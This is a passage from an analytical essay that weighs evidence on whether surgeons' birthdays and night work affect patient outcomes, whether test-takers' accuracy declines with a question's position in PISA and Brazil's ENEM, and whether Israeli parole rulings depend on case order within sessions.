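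His stronger argument is that the effect is missing in some places where it might be expected. Mortality was no higher after elective operations on birthdays, although a distracted surgeon should presumably do worse in those too. But fewer elective patients die, so a similar proportional rise would be harder to detect. Emergency patients had no more complications on birthdays either, but the researchers counted only a few kinds, such as bleeding and reopened wounds. They had also expected larger effects when the birthday fell on a Friday or the surgeon turned 40, 50 or 60, because celebrations might be more distracting then, but they found neither. These groups are small, so the failed predictions are only weak evidence against the finding.

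A more serious problem is that some surgeons avoid operating on their birthdays. On the birthday 1,805 surgeons operated, compared with 2,144 the day before and 2,027 the day after, so about 280 fewer than the average of those two days. Fixed effects don't correct for this if surgeons postpone patients who can wait and operate only on the sickest. At the birthday average of 1.14 operations per surgeon, the 280 surgeons would have added about 320 patients. If all of those patients had lived, the birthday death rate would have been 6.1%, and most of the gap would disappear. The true effect of postponement is probably much smaller, because birthday patients' predicted risk of death, based on their recorded characteristics, was almost the same as other patients' (5.5% against 5.6%). But even partial selection of this kind would leave a gap small enough to be due to chance.

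Much of the public argument was about where the paper appeared. The BMJ, a medical journal, published it in its Christmas issue, which is traditionally light-hearted. Richard Jenkins, a physician, complained that the setting and the pictures of birthday cake trivialised data that could improve care. Neuroskeptic (2020) reported his complaint in *Christmas, Death and Surgeons' Birthdays* and agreed that the choice was an error of judgement.

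Other critics thought the finding too silly to publish. In Pearls and Irritations' *Are surgeons just a little bit less careful when operating*, Peter Sainsbury, a retired public health worker, describes five hostile responses on the journal's website. They attacked the study's statistics and its authors' motives, and warned that patients would lose trust in surgeons. Sainsbury defended the study as ingenious but accepted that it might be wrong. The choice of issue doesn't affect whether the study is right, and The BMJ's press release lists the paper as peer reviewed.

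Nobody appears to have repeated the study with new data. We would learn little from a repeat of the same size, because it would have only a slightly better than even chance of a significant result even if the true effect were the full 1.3 points. The nearest comparison is *Superstition in Surgery*, which studied operations on Friday the 13th, another date that might unsettle a surgeon. The 7,349 patients who had surgery on that date, over three times as many as in the birthday group, did no worse even a year later (odds ratio 0.99, 0.94 to 1.04). But 83% of the operations in that study were elective, and Kato and colleagues found no birthday effect in elective surgery.

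### After a night at work

Lost sleep is a more obvious threat to a surgeon's performance than a birthday, and researchers have studied it in far more patients. *Outcomes of Daytime Procedures Performed by Attending Surgeons after Night Work* (Govindarajan, Urbach and colleagues, 2015) covers 12 kinds of elective daytime operation in Ontario. The researchers matched each patient whose surgeon had treated someone between midnight and 7 a.m. to a patient who had the same operation by the same surgeon after a night without such work. The study included 38,978 patients and 1,448 surgeons.

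When the surgeon had worked the night before, 22.2% of patients died, had a complication or were readmitted, compared with 22.4% when the surgeon had not. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.99, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.03. Even the top of that interval would mean only about one more patient with any of these outcomes per 200 operations. The Hospitalist reports that both groups had a death rate of 1.1% and a median operation length of 2.6 hours.

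Each group had about 19,500 patients and 210 deaths. A 23% increase, like the one on birthdays, would have meant nearly 50 more deaths after night work, and chance would rarely hide a difference that large.

A later American study, *Assessment of Perioperative Outcomes Among Surgeons Who Operated the Night Before*, had a similar result. It covers 498,234 daytime operations by 1,131 surgeons at 20 institutions. The adjusted rate of death in hospital or major complications was 5.89% when the surgeon had operated the previous night and 5.87% when the surgeon had not. Operating at night is a stricter test than treating a patient at night, which may take only a few minutes. According to NEJM Journal Watch, about 13,000 of the operations followed a night of operating. Based on that number alone, the uncertainty is about 0.4 percentage points in either direction.

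The Ontario researchers knew which surgeons had worked the night before, but not how long anyone had slept. A surgeon who saw one patient at half past midnight and then slept until seven counted as having worked that night. Including such cases could make any harm from lack of sleep look smaller. *Risks of complications by attending physicians after performing nighttime procedures* (Rothschild, Keohane and colleagues, 2009) used a closer measure, the time surgeons and obstetricians had available for sleep. Complications rose when they had less than six hours, according to KFF Health News' *Rest Assured, Surgeons’ Late-Night Work Doesn’t Cause Patients Harm, Study Says*. But the study covered only one hospital, so it carries less weight than the two large ones.

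Some surgeons may also have cancelled operations when they felt tired, or booked fewer for the day after a night on call, as Patient Safety Solutions points out in *Surgery Previous Night Does Not Impact Attending Surgeon Next Day* (2015). Nancy Baxter, one of the Ontario researchers, told KFF Health News that established surgeons control their schedules more than trainees do. The comparison leaves out cancelled operations, so the study is good evidence that patients are safe under surgeons' existing habits, but weaker evidence that a tired surgeon operates as well as a rested one. A hospital that required surgeons to work a full schedule even when tired couldn't rely on it.

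*Outcomes of Procedures Performed by Attending Surgeons after Night Work* (2015), the journal's correspondence about the study, includes a letter with another objection. According to the letter, sleep loss impairs flexible thinking and planning in a crisis but leaves well-rehearsed tasks intact. If so, harm is least likely to appear in familiar elective operations, and the researchers should have included emergencies.

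### Tired surgeons in the laboratory and over a day

A laboratory trial can control how long surgeons have been awake. *Impact of acute sleep deprivation on laparoscopic performance* (Bereuter, Fries and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 surgeons in Dresden on three exercises with keyhole-surgery instruments in a training box. In random order, each surgeon did the exercises once in the morning, when rested, and once during a night shift, usually between 1 and 2 a.m. At night they had typically been awake for 17 hours. They took a median of 192 seconds to move a set of pegs at night, compared with 142 when rested, and 168 seconds to cut out a circle, compared with 144. They did not make more errors at night than when rested.

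The surgeons may have slowed down to avoid mistakes, or they may have been sluggish. Twenty people are too few to rule out a modest increase in errors, and the sessions differed in time of day as well as in how much the surgeons had slept. The 55 medical students in the same trial were no slower overall when tired, and were faster at cutting the circle. In Ontario, real operations done the day after a night at work took as long as usual.

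*A well-rested scalpel*, a commentary arguing for guidelines on surgeon fatigue, cites simulator studies in which sleep loss reduced technical performance by 11% to 32%, but says that only about a third of clinical studies report more complications among tired surgeons. It suggests that senior surgeons partly compensate through experience and preparation, and that deaths and complications are too crude a measure to reveal subtle lapses. Both explanations are plausible, but if lapses are too subtle to affect complications in tens of thousands of patients, they matter less to those patients than the simulator figures imply. Reijmerink, van der Laan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of fatigue in surgeons on performance and patient outcome*, also describe a lack of consensus on how fatigue affects surgical performance.

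*Influence of the Surgeon's First Operation of the Day on Patient Outcomes* (Dagnino, Polazzi and colleagues, 2025) found that patients did worse after a surgeon's first operation of the day than after later ones. In 7,979 elective operations by 44 French surgeons, major adverse events followed 20.7% of first operations and 12.5% of later ones. The researchers suggest that surgeons may need to warm up, but also note that many schedule the hardest cases first. First operations lasted 125 minutes on average, compared with 72 for later ones. Adjusting for the patients' risk and the surgeon's characteristics reduced the advantage of later patients from about 40% to 15%, and better information on difficulty might remove the rest. The study is therefore poor evidence that surgeons need to warm up, but it also doesn't support the idea that fatigue makes them worse over the day.

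### Whether both findings could be right

The birthday and night-work results conflict less than they seem to. The Ontario researchers studied only elective surgery and found no effect of night work, and Kato and colleagues found no birthday effect in elective surgery either. The excess deaths Kato and colleagues found were all among emergency patients, and the Ontario study did not examine how such patients fare when the surgeon has lost a night's sleep.

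Surgeons may also guard against tiredness more than against distraction. A surgeon who has been up all night knows it, and can cancel an operation, take more time or ask a colleague for help. Few surgeons would think of a birthday as a risk, and an emergency patient often can't wait until the next day. Some of Kato and colleagues' explanations don't involve the surgeon's skill. A surgeon who is out at dinner may not return to see a patient who is getting worse, and one who wants to get home may leave more of the operation to a trainee.

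Still, chance and selection alone could explain most or all of the birthday result. The evidence on night work comes from two countries and more than 30,000 operations after a night of work, while the birthday finding depends on about 27 deaths in a single study. More data are therefore more likely to overturn the birthday finding than the one on night work.

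## Test answers by position of the question

An exam board can test whether students answer worse late in a test by putting the same question early in some papers and late in others, and assigning the papers at random. If fewer students answer the question correctly when it comes late, the difference is a **position effect**, a change in performance on a question caused by its place in the test.

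Exam boards often vary the order of questions for reasons unrelated to tiredness. In Brazil they do it to prevent cheating. The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which compares the reading, mathematics and science of 15-year-olds across countries, has more questions than one student could answer, so each gets a booklet with only some of them. For the 2009 round, the organisers sorted the questions into blocks of about half an hour and assembled standard booklets of four blocks each. Across these booklets, every block appeared once in each of the four positions, and students received their booklets at random. Comparing early and late answers to the same block is therefore close to a true experiment.

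### Declines in PISA

*An international comparison of students' ability to endure fatigue and maintain motivation* (Borgonovi and Biecek, 2016) used the test booklets of more than 450,000 students in over 60 countries to measure academic endurance, the ability to keep answering correctly at the same rate until the end of a test. The rate of correct answers tended to fall more among boys, among disadvantaged students and in reading.

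Their measure compares the first quarter of the test with the third. According to the OECD, the international organisation that runs PISA, the reasoning is that students' knowledge stays the same during a test, so any decline in performance must come from reduced effort. But a tired student may try as hard as before and still misread a question.

*Student, school, and country differences in sustained test-taking effort* (Debeer, Buchholz and colleagues, 2014) estimated the decline for 467,819 students who took the 2009 reading test in 65 countries. Performance fell during the test in every country. For an average student and a question of average difficulty, moving the question from the first block to the last reduced the chance of a correct answer by 12 percentage points, from 50% to about 38%. The drop ranged from 7 points in Finland to 20 in Greece.

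About 20% of students did at least as well on late questions as on early ones, perhaps because some made so little effort at the start that they could only improve. How much students' performance declined was almost unrelated to how well they read, so the late questions on the reading test partly measure something other than reading.

Performance also fell over the course of the test in every participating country in science in 2006 and mathematics in 2012. In mathematics, moving a question from the first block to the last lowered an average student's chance of answering an average question by about 12 percentage points in Mexico, but by only 3 in Vietnam.

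PISA has since moved to computers and now consists of two one-hour sessions, usually on different subjects. In 2022, across OECD countries, students who took reading in the second hour scored an average of 14 points lower on the PISA scale than students who took it in the first. The difference was 8 points in science and 4 in mathematics. The OECD equates 10 points in mathematics with about four percentage points of correct answers.

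Performance also fell within the hour. In mathematics, students answered 48.1% of the questions correctly in the first third of the session, 47.3% in the middle third and 44.2% in the last. That drop of almost four percentage points is more than twice the difference between students who took mathematics in the first hour (47.6%) and those who took it in the second (46.0%). The difference between hours is smaller because students partly recover during the break. They tend to do better at the start of the second hour than at the end of the first.

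For the 2025 round, the OECD again compared the two hours and found a gap of more than 10 points in reading, much as in earlier years. It also rotated three sets of science questions through the beginning, middle and end of the test for a quarter of the students. Results on the same questions fell modestly from beginning to end in most countries, and by more than four percentage points in Bulgaria, Israel and Thailand. Students in Korea and Kenya did better at the end.

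These figures are a poor guide to which country's students tire most easily. If stamina were the main cause, countries with a large second-hour drop in reading should also have one in mathematics and science, but in 2025 the drops were only weakly related across subjects. The first-hour test may matter too. Students in Chinese Taipei read better after a mathematics test than after a test of digital learning, and in Finland the reverse was true. This is an **order effect**, a change caused by which questions came before, and it is difficult to separate from a position effect when students switch subjects halfway through.

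Fatigue also does not seem to explain why PISA scores have changed over the years. Scores fell about as much in countries where fatigue had a large effect in 2025 as in countries where it had a small effect.

### Brazil's university entrance exam

PISA results have no consequences for the students who take the test, so many may lose interest. Reyes (2023), in *Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital*, studied Brazil's national exam, the ENEM, which matters a great deal to most students who take it because it largely determines which universities they can attend. It has 180 multiple-choice questions and an essay, and lasts four and a half hours on one day and five and a half on the next, with no scheduled breaks. Each day, students randomly receive one of four booklets, which contain the same questions in different orders.

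Reyes analysed answers that about 15 million high-school students gave between 2009 and 2016. The students were 7.1 percentage points more likely to answer a given question correctly at the start of the day than at the end. On average they answered 34.3% of questions correctly, so the difference is about a fifth of the average score.

The raw share of correct answers fell by 21.4 points over each day, three times as much as the position effect. Most of that fall occurred because the questions late in the day were harder. Without the shuffled booklets, a researcher might have mistaken all of it for fatigue.

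For example, 40.8% of students correctly answered a natural science question in a booklet where it was number 46, compared with 29.9% in a booklet where it was number 87. This drop of 10.9 percentage points over 41 places is unusually steep, at more than three times the average rate.

The figure of 7.1 points is partly extrapolated. The booklets shuffle questions only within each 45-question subject, so no question moves from the start of the day to the end. Reyes found that performance fell by 0.08 points for each place a question moved back, and scaled this up to the 90 questions of a full day. That is correct only if the effect is equally strong throughout the day. When he compared different questions and adjusted for their difficulty, he found a roughly steady decline, which supports the assumption, but a slightly smaller total of 5.8 points. A range of five to seven points is therefore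 a safer summary. As far as public records show, the study also hasn't been through full journal review, and Reyes still listed it as a working paper in 2026.

### Separating ability from endurance

Reyes uses the term **cognitive endurance** for the ability to sustain performance on a mentally demanding task over a long time. Each student sees a question only once, so he can't measure a student's endurance by comparing their answers to the same question in two places. He first estimates each question's difficulty as the share of students who would answer it correctly if it came first in the exam. He then fits a straight line to each student's answers over the day, adjusting for difficulty. He uses the line's height at the first question and its slope as measures of ability and endurance, respectively.

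Suppose two students both get half the questions right. The first student's chance of answering an average question correctly falls from 54% at the start of the day to 46% at the end, while the second's falls from 60% to 40%. The second student has more ability but less endurance, and would have outscored the first on a shorter exam.

Exam length can therefore affect who gets into university. Reyes calculates that halving the exam's length would narrow the score gap between richer and poorer students by 26% to 29%, because poorer students' performance falls more over the day than that of richer students of the same ability. He also calculates that scores on the shorter exam would predict later outcomes better. These are simulations, and students might prepare or pace themselves differently for a shorter exam.

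The measure works much better for groups than for individuals. Measured endurance has a standard deviation of 14.4 points, but Reyes estimates that the true differences between students have a standard deviation of only 8.8. The ratio of their squares gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.37, so most of the variance is sampling error. Among students who took the exam in two consecutive years, the correlation between their two endurance scores was 0.30, compared with 0.77 for ability. Reyes notes that common measures of risk attitudes are about as unreliable. This level of reliability may be good enough for a study of millions of people, but a university would be unwise to reject an applicant for a low endurance score.

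The slope can also be a misleading measure of endurance. A student who guesses on every question has a flat slope, which looks like excellent endurance. If a student starts with the last question and works backwards, their performance appears to improve during the test.

Still, the slope seems to reflect something lasting. Among students of equal measured ability and similar background, those one standard deviation higher in endurance earned 5.4% more per hour several years later, compared with 15.4% for ability. But a student whose performance holds up for five hours may be unusually determined rather than slow to tire, and employers could be paying for either trait.

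Practice may improve endurance. Brown, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Endurance as Human Capital*, describe an experiment with 1,600 Indian primary school pupils, in which randomly chosen pupils spent more of the school day in continuous mental activity, either mathematics problems or non-academic games. According to Reyes, the training made performance decline less. If so, the position effect depends partly on what people are used to, which matters for professionals who do long stretches of demanding work every day.

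### A simple model

Researchers usually describe position effects with a model of the odds of a correct answer. The logit of a probability P is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). In its simplest form the model is:

logit P = ability − difficulty − γ × position

Here γ (gamma) is the amount lost for each place a question moves back, and position is the number of places from the start. Take a student whose ability exactly matches the difficulty of a question. If the question comes first, the logit is 0, which corresponds to a probability of 50%. Now move it back 60 places, with a γ of 0.01. The logit becomes −0.6, and

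P = 1 / (1 + e^0.6) = 0.354

so the student's chance of answering correctly falls from 50% to about 35%.

The same shift causes a smaller percentage-point drop on very easy and very hard questions. A 90% chance of answering correctly at the start would fall to 83%, and a 10% chance would fall to 6%. The odds ratio is 0.55 in all three cases. The drop in percentage points therefore depends partly on how hard the test is, so students can appear to tire more on one test than on another even when γ is the same.

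A γ of 0.01 is a strong effect, close to the rate for the natural science question in Brazil. The average for the whole Brazilian exam works out at about 0.0035. At that rate, the student in the example would fall only to 45%.

The model also assumes that moving a question one place later lowers performance by the same amount for every student and throughout the test. Debeer and colleagues let the rate of decline differ between students, but still assumed a steady decline from block to block. That doesn't fit the 2022 mathematics results well, which fell by less than one percentage point from the first third of the test to the second and by about three from the second to the last.

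### Running out of time, losing interest or getting tired

Some students may have run out of time in the 2022 mathematics test. That would help explain both the late drop and the recovery after the break, when students start a new session with a new time limit. But lack of time can't fully explain position effects. When Debeer and colleagues analyzed the 2009 reading test, they left out the questions at the end that students never reached, and still found a decline in every country.

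Reyes makes two arguments against time pressure as the explanation for the decline in Brazil. The first is that very few students left any question unanswered. This is fairly weak evidence, because a student with two minutes left can mark the remaining answers at random. The second and better argument is that performance already declined in the first half of each day, when hardly anyone would have felt short of time. The raw figures even rise slightly at the end of each day, possibly because the approaching deadline helps students concentrate, or because some answer the last questions first.

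Lost motivation probably matters more in PISA than in the Brazilian exam. Results fell by 12 points over about 90 minutes during the 2009 PISA reading test, or 8 points per hour. In the Brazilian exam, they fell by about 7 points over four and a half to five and a half hours, or roughly 1.5 points per hour. The comparison is rough, because the Brazilian students were about three years older and the tests differ in many other ways. But a fivefold difference is hard to explain by tiredness alone, and it makes more sense if 15-year-olds stop trying on a test that doesn't count.

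The developers of an American quantitative reasoning test gave half of a large university class the questions in reverse order. *The Quantitative Reasoning for College Science (QuaRCS) Assessment, 1* reports that fatigue made little difference to how hard the questions were for students who kept trying.

 

In the same 2015 paper, the students who admitted giving up midway did often score differently depending on the order of the questions, but there were fewer than 30 of them each time the class took the test.

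High stakes reduce the problem of motivation but don't remove it. A student who badly wants a university place can still lose heart in the fourth hour. About 16% of the Brazilian students took the exam more than once, usually first as practice, a year before their results could count. In a revised version of the paper, Reyes (2024) acknowledges that he can't separate the mechanisms behind endurance. Tiredness is the most natural explanation for a decline that begins early in a long and important exam, but nobody measured how tired the students were.

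Comparing the same exam at low and high stakes would help. *Stakes and Signals*, by Reyes, Riehl and Xu, compares similar students who took one test either to assess their schools or to win places at top universities. Scores predicted success at university better when the stakes were high. This may be because students tried harder, but the researchers emphasise preparation for the test. Their result also concerns total scores, not the decline from early to late questions.

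The decline in performance during a test partly reflects skill, so it can't be treated as a measure of personality alone. In *Testing at Length If It Is Cognitive or Non-Cognitive*, Brunello, Crema and Rocco (2018) studied 19,656 Italian ten-year-olds who answered the same 46 mathematics questions in five different orders. How much a pupil's performance declined depended substantially on their earlier mathematics grade, perhaps because pupils who find the questions easy use less energy on each one. For 26% of the pupils, performance improved as the test went on.

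People can also learn from the earlier questions. Naberman, Das and colleagues (2026) randomly swapped the first and last questions of practice sets on an online learning platform. The 6,337 students gave 53,035 answers, and they got the same questions right about three percentage points more often when the questions came last. The share of correct answers rose from 32% to 35% for one group of questions and from 21% to 24% for the other. These exercises were meant to teach, and they were probably much too short to tire anyone. But a test can both teach and tire people, and a position effect measures only the combined result, so a small effect may hide a larger effect of tiredness.

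### Hard questions first

A student who meets the hardest questions first may become discouraged and do worse on the rest. Anaya, Iriberri and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Understanding Performance in Test Taking* with 18,952 volunteers who took an online challenge with ten mathematics questions. Everyone got the same questions, with four of medium difficulty in the middle. Some volunteers, chosen at random, got the three easiest questions first and the three hardest last, while others got the hardest first and the easiest last. Two other groups got a mixture.

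When the hard questions came first, 44% of people gave up before the end, compared with 30% when the easy ones came first. People who got the hard questions first also answered fewer questions correctly, 2.42 on average compared with 3.53. Quitting alone probably explains much of this gap, because anyone who gave up halfway through the hard-first version never saw the three easiest questions. The gap therefore doesn't show that hard questions made people think less clearly.

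Anaya and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect in PISA, where the random booklets also vary how hard the preceding questions are. When one part of the test was about 10 percentage points harder, students' share of correct answers in the next part was between 0.4 and 4 percentage points lower. They also left slightly more questions blank in that next part.

Neither the challenge nor PISA gave people much reason to persist. *E-Learning at Universities* (Galkiewicz, Marcus and Siedler, 2024) analysed 8,396 results from 45 online tests and exams in statistics and econometrics at two German universities. These students had more reason to persist, because the exams counted towards a degree and the tests earned bonus points. A computer shuffled the questions for each student, time was limited, and students could not return to earlier questions. Starting with one or two hard questions had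 no detectable effect on the total score.

The German students faced a milder hard start, because only their first question or two had to be hard and the rest came in random order. Their tests also lasted an hour at most. Even so, the two results are compatible, because a hard start seems to do harm mostly by making people leave, which students who need the marks don't do.

Most earlier laboratory studies also found that question order had no effect on scores, although some of the studies were very small. Anaya and colleagues describe one in which 50 students answered 100 general knowledge questions. The order made no significant difference to their performance, but students who began with the easy questions thought they had done better.

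Hard questions at the start can't explain the Brazilian result, because the booklets shuffled the questions within each subject. When a question came late, the questions before it were not consistently harder than when it came early.

### From students to experts

Nearly all of this evidence comes from school and university students. The study closest to professional work is *Impact of Position on the Response Speed and Accuracy of Scenario Items*, a 2026 conference paper on 499 people taking a professional licensing exam. Each scenario in the exam had three questions. Candidates spent the most time on the first question, the least on the second and slightly more on the third. Accuracy depended mainly on how difficult the question was, and the pattern was the same for stronger and weaker candidates.

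The extra time on the first question probably went into reading and understanding the scenario. *Does it matter if you answer slowly?* (2010) describes a similar pattern over whole tests, where people start slowly and speed up towards the end, with no systematic effect on their scores. So a change of pace alone doesn't show that someone's judgment is getting worse.

But the licensure study can't show whether future professionals tire during a long exam, because "position" there means first, second or third within a scenario. At the average Brazilian rate, moving a question back two places would reduce the share of correct answers by less than 0.2 percentage points, which a study of 499 people would be very unlikely to detect. To test for fatigue, researchers would have to move whole scenarios from the beginning of the exam to the end.

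The effects may be smaller in experts than in students, because experts have years of practice and many can take a break or slow down when they need to. Experts may also have had more endurance to begin with. Reyes found that high-endurance students were more likely to end up in high-paying firms, and that the wage premium for endurance was largest in jobs where a lapse of attention can do serious damage, such as those in aviation and chemical plants.

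On the other hand, an expert's working day is usually longer than an exam, and the hundredth routine case may be duller than the hundredth exam question. Reyes cites earlier studies in which, as the day went on, doctors made more diagnostic mistakes, nurses washed their hands less often, financial analysts made less accurate forecasts and baseball umpires made more wrong calls. In most such work the cases don't come in random order, and court hearings rarely do either, so the late cases may differ from the early ones.

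If the average Brazilian effect carried over unchanged to experts, one who started the day with 90% accuracy would fall to about 87% after 90 cases. That drop would add many mistakes over thousands of cases, but it would be hard to see in any one expert's record. If experts often differ on the same case even when rested, the drop would also explain only a small part of their disagreement.

Researchers could measure the effect in experts directly by giving them the same cases in different random orders. Shuffling is also worthwhile in studies that aren't about fatigue, such as those where experts answer a long set of questions to provide a human baseline for an AI system. Without shuffling, the questions at the end will look harder for people than they are.

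## Judges' rulings by the order of cases

Courts rarely hear cases in random order, so a study of judges has to rely on whatever sets the order of the day's hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), the most famous study of this kind, covers 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges headed two parole boards, which decide whether prisoners can leave prison early, and had more than 20 years' experience on average. About four in five cases were requests for parole. The rest were about matters such as moving to another prison or removing a tracking device.

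A judge heard about 23 cases a day, for about six minutes each. A late-morning snack and a lunch break divided the day into three sessions. About 65% of rulings favoured the prisoner at the start of each session, and the share fell to nearly zero by the end. Over the whole day, the share was 36%.

The pattern remained after Danziger and colleagues included fixed effects for each judge and adjusted for the prisoner's offence, earlier prison terms, time served and access to a rehabilitation programme. Among men with a rehabilitation programme and no earlier prison terms, between 52% and 63% of those in the first three cases of a session succeeded, depending on how long they had served, compared with between 9% and 27% of those in the last three.

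The researchers suggested that repeated decisions wear judges down until they choose the easier option, which is known as decision fatigue. Refusing a request leaves the prisoner where he is and seems to take less work. Unfavourable rulings took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favourable ones, and their written verdicts were about half as long. But nobody measured how tired or hungry the judges were. Every break also included both food and rest, so even if breaks do change rulings, the study can't show that hunger is the reason. The finding is popularly called the "hungry judge effect", but the researchers didn't claim that hunger was the cause.

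Almost half of the rulings counted as "unfavourable" only postponed the decision, usually for about a month. Outright refusals made up only about a third of all rulings, so some of the prisoners who appeared late in a session had to wait for a decision rather than serve their full sentence.

### Prisoners without lawyers

The conclusion depends on the order of cases being unrelated to their merits. Danziger and colleagues report that the order usually depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and that the judge knew nothing about the next case when choosing to take a break.

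Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, disputed this after collecting another 227 decisions and interviewing lawyers, a parole judge and other people involved. They reported that boards try to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually come last in a session. According to their figures, quoted by Chatziathanasiou (2022) in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, about a third of prisoners had no lawyer, and 15% of them succeeded, compared with 35% of those with one. The critics also suspected that lawyers with several clients present their strongest cases first.

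This is a serious flaw in the study, but the lack of lawyers can't explain the whole curve. Even if every prisoner at the start of a session had a lawyer and nobody at the end did, the success rate would fall only from 35% to 15% on these figures. The reported fall was about three times as large. Lawyers who put their best cases first would add to the fall, but nobody has measured by how much.

In *Reply to Weinshall-Margel and Shapard*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) said that case order and meal breaks still predicted the rulings after they took lawyers into account, and denied that cases were grouped by prison. Chatziathanasiou finds the reply inconclusive, because the researchers knew the prison of origin for only five of the 50 days and did not report whether adjusting for lawyers made the effect smaller. The researchers' account of the order has a further problem, because a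 lawyer's arrival can't determine when a prisoner without a lawyer appears.

### The last case before a break

A judge who never tires could produce a similar curve by planning the day sensibly. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) simulated a judge who has a rough time limit for each session. A case that would exceed the limit is put off and becomes the first one after the break. Since favourable rulings take longer, the judge is more likely to put off a case that will end well for the prisoner.

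Suppose a judge applies the same standard to 100 cases waiting in random order, and 36 of them deserve a favourable ruling. Five minutes remain before lunch. According to Glöckner, 12% of the favourable cases and 46% of the unfavourable ones are short enough to finish in that time. That is about 4 favourable cases and 29 unfavourable ones, so a case heard in those five minutes has a 13% chance of success. Among the 66 or so cases that are too long, 48% are favourable, so the first prisoner after lunch has a better chance than the overall 36%.

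However, the example probably overstates how strong this mechanism was. Glöckner's 12% and 46% result from a standard deviation of about two minutes in ruling times, whereas Danziger and colleagues reported standard deviations of about five. With a standard deviation of five minutes, the same calculation gives a 27% chance of success in the last five minutes, not 13%. When times vary that much, favourable and unfavourable cases overlap more in length, so avoiding long cases does less to separate them. Glöckner also simulated ruling times with a more realistic, skewed distribution and reports a similar curve, but the size of the drop will depend on the spread there too.

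The mechanism also requires the judge to guess how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say that judges had no details in advance, but a thick file or the presence of a lawyer might be enough of a clue.

Glöckner found that a smaller part of the pattern could appear even if the judge had no idea how long the next case would take. Danziger and colleagues had left the last 5% of cases in each session out of their graph to avoid relying on the few very long sessions. If a judge stops once time has run out, the last case is more likely to be a long one, and therefore more likely to end in a favourable ruling. Leaving it out makes the end of the session look harsher. In the simulation, this produced a downward slope only when successive rulings were also correlated, as they were in the real data.

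In the original results, the pattern after lunch fits Glöckner's explanation better than fatigue. The first prisoner after lunch had about 18 times the odds of success of prisoners later in the same session, with an interval from about 8 to 41. The odds ratio was only 2.4 for the second prisoner, and the third had no clear advantage. A judge refreshed by lunch should still be fresh twelve minutes later, whereas a case put off from the morning would be heard first. The morning results fit Glöckner's explanation less well. The second prisoner of the day did at least as well as the first, and Chatziathanasiou notes that Glöckner concedes he can't explain the high success rate at the start of the day.

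The evidence for a steady decline is also weaker than the evidence for an advantage in coming first. Two of the eight judges made about 40% of the rulings. When the researchers left those two out, the first case after each break still had an advantage, but the decline over the day was less than half as steep and no longer statistically significant.

### An implausibly large effect

The psychologist Daniël Lakens rejects the finding because the effect is implausibly large. In Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges* (2017), he cites Glöckner's calculation that a fall from 65% to 5% equals a difference of 1.96 standard deviations, about the difference in height between young Dutch men and women. Lakens argues that if hunger affected the mind this strongly, nobody would need a study to discover it, schools would stop teaching before lunch, and driving at that hour would be illegal. He also notes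 that people tend to feel sleepy after lunch, when these judges were supposedly at their best.

Danziger and colleagues surveyed 16 members of parole boards. Fifteen said that the order of cases made no difference to rulings, and none recognised the pattern in the data. The researchers suggested that people missed it because the near-zero rates of favourable rulings come from the latest cases in each session. Across the first 80% of cases, the rate falls by about 45 percentage points rather than 65. The famous curve therefore exaggerates the effect for most prisoners.

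Lakens makes a good case that hunger doesn't explain the full drop, but his argument doesn't rule out a smaller effect. His claim that psychologists should dismiss the finding altogether is less convincing, because unrepresented prisoners, postponed cases and modest fatigue could each contribute to a large drop.

### New data from the same courts

Two of the original researchers, with two new colleagues, later reported a smaller effect. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, analysed 804 newly collected rulings on parole requests from 2005, 2006 and 2008. The success rate fell from 60% to around 30% within a session. They kept the last cases of each session in the data, and suggest this may be one reason the fall was smaller than in the 2011 study.

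Converting each result with the formula that Glöckner used shows how much the effect has shrunk:

| Comparison | Favourable rulings, early to late | Odds ratio | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danziger and colleagues, first 95% of each session | 65% to 5% | 35 | 1.96 |
| Danziger and colleagues, first 80% of each session | 65% to 20% | 7.4 | 1.1 |
| Meier and colleagues, all cases | 60% to 30% | 3.5 | 0.7 |

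An effect of 0.7 is still large for psychology, but not impossible. After adjustment for the judge, the prisoner and other factors, each later place in the session lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points (interval about 0.8 to 2.0). The tenth prisoner's chance would therefore be about 12 points lower than the first's.

Meier and colleagues also tested the earlier objections. Prisoners in the first three cases were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than the others, and having a lawyer was associated with an 18-point higher chance of parole. Multiplying the two gives a gap of about 3 points, so lawyers explain only a small part of the decline. The decline also appeared both among prisoners with a lawyer and among those without one.

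Their tests of Glöckner's explanation vary in quality. They argue that if judges put off long cases, hearings should be longer at the start of a session, and they found no such trend. But in the 2011 data, favourable and unfavourable rulings differed in length by only about two minutes. A fall in favourable rulings from 60% to 30% would therefore shorten the average hearing by well under a minute, too little for their data to detect. In a better test, they removed the first three or the last three cases of each session, where postponed cases should have the most influence. The decline in favourable rulings shrank but didn't disappear, which suggests that time management explains only part of it.

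The order of cases remains the weakest point. Officials told the researchers that the prison service had set the order at random, which differs from the explanation given in 2011. A random order would also be unlikely to spread lawyers so unevenly.

Another result in the same paper adds to the doubt. Prisoners who appeared later in a session were more likely to return to prison after their release, by about one percentage point for each place. Meier and colleagues attribute this to the refusal of parole, and calculate that early release reduces a prisoner's chance of returning by 64 percentage points. That is hard to believe, since prisoners released early left only about six months sooner on average, and only half of those who served their full sentence came back. The estimate applies to borderline prisoners, who may differ from the rest, and its interval runs from about 13 points to more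 than 100, so the true figure could be much lower. A simpler explanation for both findings is that the prisoners who appeared late may have been riskier in ways the files didn't record, which would have made them more likely both to be refused parole and to reoffend.

Meier and colleagues reply that 11 of the 12 characteristics they checked did not vary with a prisoner's place in the session. They calculate that unrecorded differences between prisoners would have to matter more than three times as much as the recorded ones to explain the decline in parole. This makes hidden differences a less likely explanation, but the files did not record pending charges or what was said at the hearing. Their work is also a discussion paper by part of the original team, using the same courts, so it is not an independent replication. Success rates probably did fall within sessions, but by much less than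 in the famous graph, and it is still unclear how much of the fall the judges caused.

### The influence of the previous ruling

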